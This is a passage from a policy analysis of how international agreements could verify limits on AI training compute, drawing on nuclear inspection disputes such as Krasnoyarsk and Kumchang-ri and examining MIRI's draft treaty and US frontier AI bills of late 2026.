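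Nobody has yet used these methods to verify an AI agreement, but they would suit a data center fairly well. Inspectors could count racks and cables with every screen off, and would learn how much computing the site could do but not what it had computed.

The most ambitious approach, which is still only a design, would confirm that no large training run had taken place and reveal nothing else. There are two main ways to do this. The first is to divide the chips into small groups with slow connections between them. Each group could run a model, but the groups would exchange data too slowly to train a very large one together. Inspectors would only have to check the cables. But this would rule out lawful training on the same chips, and developers are getting better at training over slow connections.

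The second way is to check a sample of the work. Devices on the network would record a short code for each piece of data that passed through. Nobody could reconstruct the data from its code, and the operator would keep the data itself. Inspectors would later pick some codes at random, and a sealed computer would check whether the matching data was consistent with the declared work and report only whether it passed.

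Harack and colleagues outline a scheme of this general kind, with simple verification devices in ordinary data centers and a separate data center that both sides have inspected and trust to do the confidential calculations. Neither the devices nor the trusted data center exists yet. An intelligence agency would also have to accept equipment in its building that a rival helped design. If inspectors could ask unlimited questions, even yes-or-no answers would gradually reveal secrets, so the parties would have to agree on the questions beforehand.

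### Would a declaration help an enemy choose targets?

Security officials can object that even totals and locations are useful to an enemy, who could use a list of sites to choose what to bomb or sabotage and a total to judge how much computing a military has and whether it has too little. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements.

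The objection is fairly weak for large sites. A rival with good satellites can probably find most data centers that draw hundreds of megawatts, and Amazon announced how much capacity it was adding for the government. Countries have also shared such information in confidence before. Under New START, the United States and Russia told each other the locations of their missile silos, which are more obvious targets than data centers, and kept the coordinates from the public. The exchanges continued until Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

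The objection is much stronger for a 10-megawatt site that looks like an ordinary building, because an enemy might not already know where it is. A government could include such sites in a declared total without giving their addresses, but then inspectors couldn't visit them.

Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A government could put its large classified clusters on separate campuses, where inspectors could count the chips without going near a headquarters or a weapons laboratory. An agreement might also let it keep up to 5,000 H100-equivalents at each undeclared site. One site of that size would need about 19 months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Twenty of them would have as much capacity as a 100,000-chip cluster, so the agreement would also have to limit the total across all undeclared sites.

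## Have rivals managed to explain such evidence away before?

A government with unexplained compute will probably offer an innocent explanation, and its rivals will have to decide whether to believe it. Governments have had similar arguments about nuclear weapons and missile defenses since the 1960s. In the four cases below, false explanations convinced few experts for long, but they often delayed a settlement by years.

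| Case | What observers found | Innocent explanation | Who judged | Time taken | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium, 1992–93 | Plutonium and waste that didn't match | The suspect sites were military | The IAEA's Board | 9 months | North Korea had separated more than it declared, but nobody established how much |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–89 | A huge radar deep inside the Soviet Union | It tracked spacecraft | Nobody, until the Soviet Union confessed | 6 years | It broke a treaty |
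| Vela flash, 1979 | A double flash over the southern ocean | A small meteoroid | A White House panel | 6 to 8 months | Probably a nuclear test |
| Kumchang-ri, 1998–99 | A large underground site | It wasn't nuclear | American visitors | 10 months | The tunnels were empty |

### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea sent the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. It claimed to have separated plutonium from used fuel only once, in 1990, and showed inspectors less than 100 grams. Inspectors could test this claim because the composition of plutonium and of the waste left over depends on the history of the fuel. By July the results for the plutonium and the waste didn't fit together, which implied that there was more of both. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, the agency's head, compared them to mismatched gloves.

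The samples could not show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. A few kilograms are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste, so inspectors looked for that. At one site they had seen a one-storey building containing military equipment. American satellite photographs taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping now hid. At another site, photographs showed workers using earth and trees to cover what looked like a waste store.

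North Korea replied that both sites were military. It also objected that the inspectors had used information from a third party, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Blix answered that military equipment could not exempt a site from inspection when there was evidence of nuclear activity, and offered to discuss how to protect military secrets. In February 1993 the agency showed the photographs to its Board, which represents member governments, in a closed session. On April 1 the Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement.

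North Korea failed to explain the evidence away but still kept the sites closed. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, reports that the UN Security Council only invited it to comply. A 1994 deal with the United States then froze North Korea's plutonium production but delayed access to the sites for at least five years. Fischer writes that Washington had in effect accepted not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated. About ten years after North Korea's declaration, the IAEA still could not verify it.

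### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against missiles. It let each country build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outward, because a radar farther inland might help guide interceptors. In July 1983 American intelligence discovered a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border.

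Soviet negotiators said the Siberian radar would track spacecraft. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) describes a secret American analysis that rejected this explanation because the radar's location and angle would prevent it from following the launch or landing of crewed Soviet spacecraft. The radar also resembled known Soviet warning radars and would fill the last gap in their coverage.

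Soviet officials privately knew that the accusation was correct. In an internal note from December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, they acknowledged that the radar contradicted the treaty. The following year, senior officials discussed trading concessions on the radar for concessions on American radars in Greenland and Britain, which they said were also illegal (*Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, National Security Archive).

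In September 1987 Moscow let three Democratic congressmen and their advisers tour the radar site for four hours. The visitors took about 1,000 photographs and concluded that the radar was unlikely ever to be usable for missile defense and did not violate the treaty "at this time," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). The Reagan administration rejected this conclusion.

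The visit did not settle the dispute because the two sides had not agreed on what it should test. The treaty's rule concerned the radar's location and the direction it faced, and a satellite could show both. That April, a Swedish company had released a commercial satellite photograph that appeared to confirm the American accusation, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported.

The Soviet foreign minister publicly admitted the violation in October 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Michael Krepon explains in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that the Soviet Union had built an ordinary warning radar in the wrong place to save money, since a permitted site in the far north would have had harsh weather and no infrastructure. The Reagan administration was right about the violation but apparently wrong that the radar was meant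 to direct a missile defense. An undeclared data center might also break a rule for a much more ordinary reason than its discoverers fear.

### The flash over the southern ocean

On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash like that of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. The next month, a CIA-sponsored panel found the signals consistent with an explosion. The main suspects were Israel and South Africa, which denied any knowledge of a test.

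*New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) describes how awkward the event was for President Carter. He had just negotiated peace between Israel and Egypt, and a finding against Israel could have put him under pressure to impose sanctions. The White House asked eight scientists to judge the technical evidence, including whether the signal was a false alarm. In spring 1980 they concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion and might have come from a small meteoroid hitting the satellite.

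The panel's scientists had real grounds for doubt. The satellite was more than two years past its design life, parts of the signal were unusual, and aircraft had found no radioactive fallout. But Carter had written in his diary that February that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb. A senior American intelligence official called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations," citing sounds recorded underwater.

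Later research suggests that the flash was a nuclear test. De Geer and Wright's *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2018) uses the underwater recordings and traces of radioactive iodine in Australian sheep to argue that a small nuclear explosion was plausible. An earlier paper by Wright found the meteoroid explanation much less likely than the White House panel assumed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A double-flash from the past and Israel’s nuclear arsenal* (2018) reports that nearly all independent observers who have studied the panel's conclusion now deride it. Burr and Cohen also think a test is the more likely explanation, but they call the debate "somewhat inconclusive."

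The most successful innocent explanation in these four cases therefore came from the government that detected the flash, which had reasons to avoid blaming Israel. A government that discovered unexplained compute use in an ally's data center might also want to believe it was a counting error.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that American satellites had photographed thousands of North Koreans digging into a mountain, and that intelligence analysts suspected a secret reactor. The suspicion was reasonable, given North Korea's false declaration six years earlier. FAS's *Kumchangni* reports that a South Korean legislator claimed North Korea would soon be able to make eight to ten nuclear weapons a year.

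North Korea denied that the site was nuclear. It first said it stored food there and asked for $300 million to let Americans look, as NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* recounts. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* describes the deal, in which North Korea agreed to visits and the United States supported a project to grow more potatoes. North Korea also received a large amount of food aid, which American officials said was not payment for access.

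Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site in May 1999. They could work "in the manner the US deemed necessary," according to the official statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). They measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex and found mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The State Department concluded that the site was unsuitable for a plutonium-producing reactor. A second team found the tunnels still empty a year later, according to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

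This visit worked because inspectors could test the accusation by measuring the tunnels. The visit could not rule out later use, and the State Department noted that the site could support a reactor after substantial modifications. Inspectors would have more trouble with an empty data center, because an operator could install chips there much faster than North Korea could have modified the tunnels.

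### Why some denials failed

An innocent explanation is useful to an honest government only if other governments can check it. They could check North Korea's claim that Kumchang-ri was not nuclear by looking inside. They could also check the Soviet claim about spacecraft, which was false. Nobody could examine the supposed meteoroid, so the White House panel's explanation was hard to disprove.

The accuser also needs evidence it can show others. The IAEA had taken its own samples in North Korea, and the United States let the agency show the satellite photographs to its Board. In the Vela case, the US Navy's analysis of the underwater sounds was still secret in 2016, so outsiders could not use it to settle the matter.

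North Korea had accepted the IAEA as its inspector before the dispute began. It later accused the agency of bias, but the agency's Board still approved the demand for access without a vote. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about Krasnoyarsk in a joint commission, which had no neutral member to decide between them. The scientists on the White House panel were distinguished, but the administration that appointed them had a strong interest in what they concluded.

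Access helped most when visitors could see the whole site and knew what they were testing. The inspectors in North Korea saw only the upper storey of the building and learned little about it, and the congressmen who visited Krasnoyarsk answered a different question from the one in the treaty.

Even when all these conditions hold, a guilty government may refuse to comply. The Soviet Union agreed to tear down its radar because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a new arms treaty. North Korea had less to gain from opening its waste sites than from bargaining over them.

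### Three inspections or seven?

Disagreement about verification can also prevent an agreement. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three.

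The original American figure was 20. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that this would have let inspectors check a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If inspectors chose among them at random, their chances of visiting the site of at least one secret test would be:

| Inspections a year | If 1 of the 100 tremors is a test | If 10 are tests |
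|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Inspectors would have done better than this by choosing the most suspicious tremors. The number of inspections still mattered, since a government planning ten secret tests would have been about twice as likely to be caught with seven inspections as with three. But no one could calculate how much risk of cheating was acceptable.

A misunderstanding made the dispute worse. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes conversations without an interpreter that apparently left Soviet officials thinking the Americans would accept two to four inspections. The American negotiator insisted he had suggested eight to ten. President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but he had to satisfy skeptical military leaders and senators.

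Khrushchev feared that inspectors would be spies, and later wrote that they would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position." In July he withdrew the offer of inspections. The treaty both countries signed the following month banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but allowed them underground.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses this dispute as a warning about AI, arguing that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. More intrusive checks would give each side more assurance but also reveal more of its secrets. Protecting those secrets would leave some uncertainty, which domestic opponents could use to demand more intrusive checks. Better AI tools for analyzing the records would make cheating easier to detect but would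 also help a rival infer secrets from them.

This describes the politics of 1963 well, and it is a serious problem for compute accounting, which needs detailed records from companies and governments. But countries can become more willing to accept inspections. Under a treaty signed in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. A harder problem, which Daley also points out, is that a country expecting to gain a lasting advantage from AI may see no benefit in warning its rival.

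### How well nuclear inspections have worked

The strongest nuclear inspection system has no known major failures, and Baker found the same for the strongest ways of verifying missile limits and test bans. No country is known to have even tried to divert enough material for a bomb from sites that the IAEA was monitoring under comprehensive agreements.

The early record on undeclared sites was much worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under agreements that the IAEA was enforcing, and its inspectors did not notice. Iraq ran part of its weapons program in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. The full program came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Experts whom Baker cites blame this weakness partly on negotiators' assumptions that intelligence agencies would report secret facilities and that most countries could not build them.

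Since the late 1990s, many countries have accepted stronger rules that let inspectors request access to almost any location. These rules have had only one known serious test, in Iran, where inspectors found traces of processed uranium at three undeclared sites. One success is weak evidence that the rules work, because a system that detected only half of all violations would have the same record half the time. The inspectors also work slowly. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 countries that had both a standard inspection agreement and the stronger rules.

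Baker concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, verifying AI treaties could pose difficulties similar to those nuclear inspectors had managed. This optimism is more justified for declared data centers than for hidden ones. Baker finds that the IAEA identifies suspicious sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, which seem irreplaceable. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on similar tips and have to persuade other countries that the tips were true.

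### Likely excuses for a compute anomaly

Suppose inspectors discover an undeclared site with about 100,000 H100s. The government responsible might offer any of these explanations:

| Excuse | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| The chips only run inference | Too few answers to account for the work, or samples that don't match the declared work when inspectors re-run them |
| It is a classified program | More chips than the government had declared for classified use, or cabling and records that contradict the permitted use |
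| It is a counting error | A recount by serial number, together with independent evidence that chips are running at the site |
| The image is a forgery | Matching images from unrelated companies, or a visit to the location |

Inspectors can test the claim about inference. At the rate of useful work assumed for training, the site could produce about 1.7 billion answers a day from a trillion-parameter model, each a thousand tokens long. Inference is often less efficient, but even a tenth of that would be 170 million answers a day. If the operator says that customers received them, it should be able to show matching network traffic and bills. The claim is harder to disprove if the operator says that its own AI agents used the answers, because there might be no customers and little outside traffic. Inspectors would then have to check samples of the work itself.

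A government can say that a site belongs to a classified program and then refuse to provide the evidence that would test the claim, as North Korea did with its military sites in 1993. The IAEA answered that a military purpose can justify protecting secrets during an inspection but shouldn't rule out the inspection, and the same answer would suit a data center. However, the IAEA already had samples that contradicted North Korea's declaration. Inspectors who knew only that a building used a lot of power would have a much weaker case for entering a military site.

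Counting errors are common, so inspectors should take this excuse seriously. If a registry has recorded the wrong address, the operator should be able to produce the missing chips. An honest correction may still take a long time, as it did with the plutonium residue at Tokai. If the operator finds the chips only after several weeks, inspectors need assurance that it has not borrowed them from another site.

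AI image generators have made claims of forgery more believable than they were in the 1980s. An accuser would therefore do better to show photographs from several commercial satellites than a single secret image. A government falsely accused of hiding a building could let inspectors visit the supposed site and see that nothing was there, so a refusal would be hard to explain.

The accused government might also change the subject. North Korea attacked the source of the IAEA's information, and the Soviet Union pointed to American radars. A government asked about a hidden cluster could likewise demand to inspect its rival's classified data centers, which might be fair but would not explain the missing chips.

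### False accusations

An accusation can also be mistaken or made in bad faith. Quinones (1998), in *North Korea's Underground Construction*, argued that someone in American intelligence had leaked the suspicions about Kumchang-ri to influence policy toward North Korea. Quinones, a former American diplomat who had traveled widely in the country, pointed out that underground construction was normal there. One large tunneling project he had seen was for an exhibition hall to display gifts to the country's leader.

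Because of these suspicions, which no one had yet checked, members of Congress threatened to stop paying for fuel oil that the United States had promised North Korea under the 1994 deal. The tunnels turned out to be empty, but if the funding had stopped, the suspicions might have helped to destroy an agreement that was limiting plutonium production.

A rival could also make accusations to gain access to secrets. A visit to check for forbidden training might reveal how many chips a military had, how it cooled them, or how it connected them. Sometimes, though, an accuser has no interest in an inspection. Russia once complained that a US radar at Vardø in Norway violated the same treaty as Krasnoyarsk. American and Norwegian officials replied that it only tracked space debris, an explanation very close to the Soviet excuse for Krasnoyarsk. A Russian defense official said his department did not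 plan to request an inspection, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says US Radar Violates ABM Treaty*.

Innocent governments may refuse inspections because they have other secrets to protect. Suppose a covert project's government would refuse 90% of the time and an innocent one 40% of the time. If there was a 4.5% chance that a site was covert before the refusal, the chance afterward would be:

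0.045 × 0.9 ÷ (0.045 × 0.9 + 0.955 × 0.4) = 9.6%

The refusal would double the chance that the government is guilty, but innocence would still be much more likely. If an agreement protected secrets well and only 5% of innocent governments still refused, a refusal would raise the chance of guilt to about 46%. Better protection would therefore make both cooperation and refusal more informative.

### Disputes inside one country

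People within one government may disagree as strongly as rival governments do. The White House and much of the American intelligence community disagreed about the Vela flash. The Senate had voted 93 to 2 to call the Krasnoyarsk radar a clear violation (quoted in Reagan Library, 1987), but the congressmen who visited the site still disagreed with the Reagan administration. Prominent American supporters of arms control also rejected the Soviet explanation, which made it harder to dismiss the accusation as an argument for new missile defenses.

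Disputes about AI may be especially divisive because companies would be involved. A laboratory accused of hiding a training run could say that a competitor was trying to slow it down, and the competitor might benefit from an investigation. Unlike the United States in its dispute with North Korea, a national regulator with the power to enter data centers and demand records would not need to negotiate a visit. But if the government depended on the accused company for classified computing, it would have a reason to accept a weak excuse. An independent auditor could examine the company's records without giving them to the competitor, though both companies would have more reason to trust the result if they had agreed on the auditor before the dispute.

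## How would a trigger have to be written to withstand dispute?

A trigger would best withstand dispute if it depended on a failure to explain missing chips or undeclared power use, without anyone first having to prove what the chips had done. A government accused of forbidden training can argue for years about what its chips were computing, but it has much less room to argue about whether it accounted for them by a certain date. MIRI's draft treaty comes fairly close to such a rule, but it would let the United States and China block inspections of their own sites. No rule of this kind appears in published descriptions of the main American bills.

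### Two ways to write the rule

A treaty could make either of these statements the trigger:

- A country has carried out a prohibited training run.
- A country has not explained a discrepancy of more than 5,000 H100-equivalents to the inspectorate within 21 days.

To apply the first rule, inspectors have to find out what the chips computed. The accused government holds most of that evidence, and an operator can delete job records in minutes. To apply the second rule, inspectors need to know the size of the gap, when they asked about it and what reply they got. Getting rid of fifty thousand chips is much harder than deleting job records.

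Countries could still dispute the measurement under the second rule, so the treaty should fix in advance which records form the baseline and how large an error they may contain. If a country has a million chips and its national count has a standard error of 1%, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is about 33,000 chips. A limit of 5,000 chips would be meaningless for that count, though it could work for a single site or shipment.

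The two sides could also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Saying that the chips are in storage shouldn't be enough. The treaty could require serial numbers, an address and a chance to check a random sample, and treat the gap as explained once inspectors had located and counted enough chips to bring it below 5,000.

The dispute over Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, has had no such deadline. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in Congress in early December at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had been unaware of chips being diverted to China through the company. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on whether he had really "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, as he had told Bloomberg. Under the second rule, someone would have had to produce the serial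 numbers long before the hearings.

### How each side could abuse it

A hostile accuser could use the rule to collect secrets, by repeatedly asking about a rival's military sites or by inflating the baseline until a gap appeared. The rule could guard against this by requiring two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses, such as a gap in the chip records and an undeclared power load, before anyone has to answer.

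The treaty could also limit the number of visits. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. If one of a country's 1,000 candidate sites were covert, 20 random visits would have a 2% chance of reaching it. If inspectors instead chose among sites flagged by the screening test from the earlier example, which flags about 20 innocent sites for each covert one, the chance would be roughly 90%.

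The accused government could waste these visits by making innocent sites look suspicious, so visits that it causes by missing a deadline should not count toward the limit. It could also split its missing chips into 20 gaps of 4,000, each below the trigger. The inspectorate would therefore have to add up gaps across the whole country. The government could also change its explanation on the day of each deadline, so a new explanation should not extend the deadline.

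A cheater benefits from delay because training can continue while officials exchange letters. A cluster of 50,000 H100s takes 58 days to perform 10^26 FLOP but only 14 hours to perform 10^24. If a treaty banned runs above 10^24 FLOP, an exchange of letters would be too slow to stop a violation, so any undeclared chips would have to stay off until the dispute was over.

### MIRI's draft agreement

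The most detailed treaty text is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), which has 15 articles with a commentary on each. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. A technical body would keep the registers and coordinate inspections. The numbers in the text are the drafters' best guesses.

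| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training runs above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of existing models, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The country must give notice and show the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve in writing |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Each country must move them into declared facilities and register them within 120 days, then update the register every 90 days |
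| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice, and approval from the technical body |
| Broken or surplus chips | They count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction |

These limits are strict enough that they would have made DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, illegal. The drafters chose 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, because very few individuals own that many. They calculate that such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming fast, low-precision arithmetic. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second per chip, it would need five years to reach 10^24.

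After the first 120 days, an undeclared cluster above the limit would be a violation whatever it was computing. An inspector who found 50,000 unregistered chips in a warehouse would not have to prove that anyone had trained a model. If someone had trained a model beyond the limits without permission, the presumed aim under the draft would be superintelligence, so claiming a harmless purpose would not be a defense.

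The draft also protects people who report "concealed chips" or "undeclared data centers". Governments may not punish them or their relatives, confidentiality agreements cannot stop them from reporting, and member countries must offer them asylum. The draft doesn't promise them money, because a government might see that as paying its citizens to betray it.

### What the draft leaves to judgment

The registration rule treats very different clusters alike. Eight Blackwell chips, which fit in a single server, have about as much computing power as 20 H100s. A laboratory that forgot to register one server and a government hiding 50,000 chips would both be in violation. The draft leaves the Executive Council to decide how seriously to take each case.

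The draft sets deadlines for answering an accusation but no penalty for missing them. The accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If the reply is late or unconvincing, the accuser may ask the Council for help or request an inspection. The draft would be harder to evade if it counted a failure to explain as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest for refusals to cooperate.

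Inspections require "credible information", which the draft doesn't define, and the consent of every Council member. Once the Council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search vehicles leaving it. This procedure would probably work well against a smaller country, but the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory, and apparently also a finding that it had broken the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

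The draft is much more permissive about force. Any member may take "Protective Actions", including sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes, if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. The member should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency, and should publish its reasons. The Council reviews the action afterward. A government suspicious of China could therefore fail to get an inspection but still claim a right to bomb the site.

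The veto over visits is the draft's most serious flaw as a trigger, because visits are the simplest way to resolve a doubt and the easiest to block. The drafters may have had little choice, since neither power is likely to join an agreement that others could use against it without its consent. One compromise would be to keep the veto for penalties but remove it for visits.

### Limits in other proposals

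Koopmanschap and Barten found FLOP limits in four of the eight proposals they compared. The other three are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The last two columns below show the smallest cluster of H100s that could complete a banned run in a year.

| Proposal | Ban above | License or monitoring above | H100s | Power |
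|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 80 | 0.1 megawatts |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 FLOP | None given | 800 | 1 megawatt |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 79,000 | 100 megawatts |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 79,000 | 100 megawatts |

Inspectors looking for a violation of MIRI's ban would need to find clusters small enough to fit in a shipping container. Five unregistered clusters of 16 H100s each could together provide enough computing for a banned run in about a year. The draft forbids linking them, and slow connections would delay the work, but no one would have a list of their locations. It acknowledges that finding clusters below 100 chips "may start to become quite difficult".

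Enforcing a limit of 10^25 FLOP requires finding sites that look like hospitals from outside. For a limit of 10^27 FLOP, satellites and electricity records could be enough unless a government made a serious effort to hide the site. However, *A Narrow Path* would also require licenses above 10^17 FLOP a second (about 100 H100s), and *Keep the Future Human* would require them above 10^18 (about 1,000). Those licenses would be much harder to enforce than the bans.

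A high limit is therefore easier to enforce but allows more dangerous models, and any fixed limit becomes less protective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a trigger of 5,000 H100-equivalents should drop to about 1,700 after one year and 560 after two. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately, but a change needs the Council's approval to last beyond 30 days. The limit in force on the day of the query should apply until the case is closed, to prevent accusations that the rules changed during the dispute.

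### An illustration: 60 megawatts and 50,000 missing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should trigger a response and how countries should settle disputes. The following procedure is one hypothetical answer. It assumes a treaty that bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP and treats any unexplained gap above 5,000 H100-equivalents as a reason to ask questions.

The inspectorate's register shows that 50,000 H100s entered a country and never arrived at a declared site. Separately, infrared images and electricity records show an undeclared building that draws 60 megawatts, enough for about 46,000 H100s. The two numbers are close, but that could be a coincidence.

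| Stage | Days | Evidence needed to begin | What the government must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0 to 5 | The overdue serial numbers and the two sets of power measurements | An acknowledgment within 36 hours and an explanation by day 5 |
| Records | 5 to 12 | An explanation that leaves more than 5,000 chips unlocated, or no explanation | Serial numbers with addresses, delivery papers and electricity bills |
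| Visit | 12 to 17 | Records that are missing, contradict each other, or still leave more than 5,000 chips unlocated | Access within 24 hours, with secret equipment covered |
| Decision | 17 to 21 | The inspectors' count, or a record of the missed deadline | A written reply |

The time limits for acknowledgment, explanation and access come from MIRI's draft, and the others are guesses. In the 21 days between the query and the decision, 50,000 H100s could perform 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of a banned run. That is too little to finish a run started on the day of the query, but a run started 40 days earlier could finish before the decision. The treaty should therefore also require the government to switch off undeclared chips by day 5, which the inspectorate could check from the building's heat and power use.

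Suppose the government replies that the building is a cryptocurrency mine and the chips are in crates at a port. Inspectors could check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips at the port and look at the machines in the building. If they confirmed both claims, the case would end without anyone having to decide whether the government had acted suspiciously.

The government might instead say that the chips belong to a classified program. If its declared total for classified use covered only 40,000 of them, the case would continue, because the other 10,000 are above the limit.

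If inspectors found the chips running in the undeclared building, they could record a registration violation that same day. Investigators could then take months to determine separately whether the chips had trained a forbidden model, with the chips switched off in the meantime.

Finally, if the government refused the visit or missed a deadline, the inspectorate would declare a default, meaning only that the government had failed to account for the chips. At the refusal rates assumed earlier (90% for guilty governments and 40% for innocent ones), a refusal would raise the chance that the site is covert from 69% to 83% if the two warning signs were independent, or from 8% to 16% if they probably shared an innocent cause.

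The penalty for a default should therefore be serious but reversible. The other countries could stop the government's chip imports on day 21 and resume them when it located the chips. This would hurt a government with secrets to protect, but would do much less damage than a mistaken air strike. It would also give an innocent government a reason to prove its case some other way.

### Threats of disruption without a treaty

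Governments may never agree on a procedure like this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes an alternative in which states watch each other's AI projects and threaten to sabotage any attempt at dominance. This arrangement, called "mutual assured AI malfunction" by analogy with nuclear deterrence, needs no inspection agency and doesn't depend on the suspect's cooperation.

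Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for such disruption: Stuxnet, the computer attack reportedly carried out by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They also consider the threat of force essential to their own proposed treaty, and they put that threat in writing partly to limit its misuse. A treaty and a threat of disruption can therefore be combined.

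Critics object that a state could misread ambiguous signals. A state that attacked every site flagged by the screening test described above would mostly hit innocent ones. Even a correct count of a rival's chips wouldn't reveal how close the rival was to building a dangerous model. The rival could misread events too, for example by mistaking an ordinary power failure for sabotage. A government that expects attacks on its large data centers also has a reason to hide or disperse its chips, which would make later signals harder to interpret.

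This objection is strong where states act on a single measurement and cannot ask about it first. Rivals could reduce the danger without a treaty by stating publicly how large an unexplained gap would worry them and how long they would wait for an answer. Scher and colleagues recommend setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials now. A government could still lie over a hotline, but an innocent one would have time to correct a mistake.

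### Laws and bills in late 2026

Three frontier AI bills were before the US Congress in early December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Their summary does not mention a response to unexplained compute in any of the bills.

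The SAFE AI Act draft has the most useful powers for this purpose. It would let a federal AI office limit companies' "inputs to the development of frontier models", the most obvious of which is compute. The office could presumably set a compute limit and demand an explanation for any excess. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and a rule for known companies would do little to help find undeclared projects.

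The draft's emergency power would be available almost immediately, but it depends on a judgment about danger. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A draft bill from the AI company Anthropic sets numerical thresholds for harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports them as more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Even with these thresholds, a company could still dispute whether its model would cause that much harm.

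Some rules already set a deadline for reporting to a named authority, such as the EU AI Act's two-week limit for giving notice of a large training run. An earlier version of California's frontier AI law gave developers 15 days to report critical incidents to the attorney general, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Both deadlines start from something the developer knows about, and neither rule lets an outsider trigger the deadline by pointing to chips or electricity that the developer has not explained.

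Another draft American bill would require data center operators to report information about their sites. King & Spalding's *from voluntary engagement to mandatory access* points out that the bill lets states collect the reports and impose fines, but names no federal regulator to collect penalties where a state chooses not to. An unexplained-discrepancy rule with the same gap would fail at the first missed deadline, because no one would be responsible for declaring a default.

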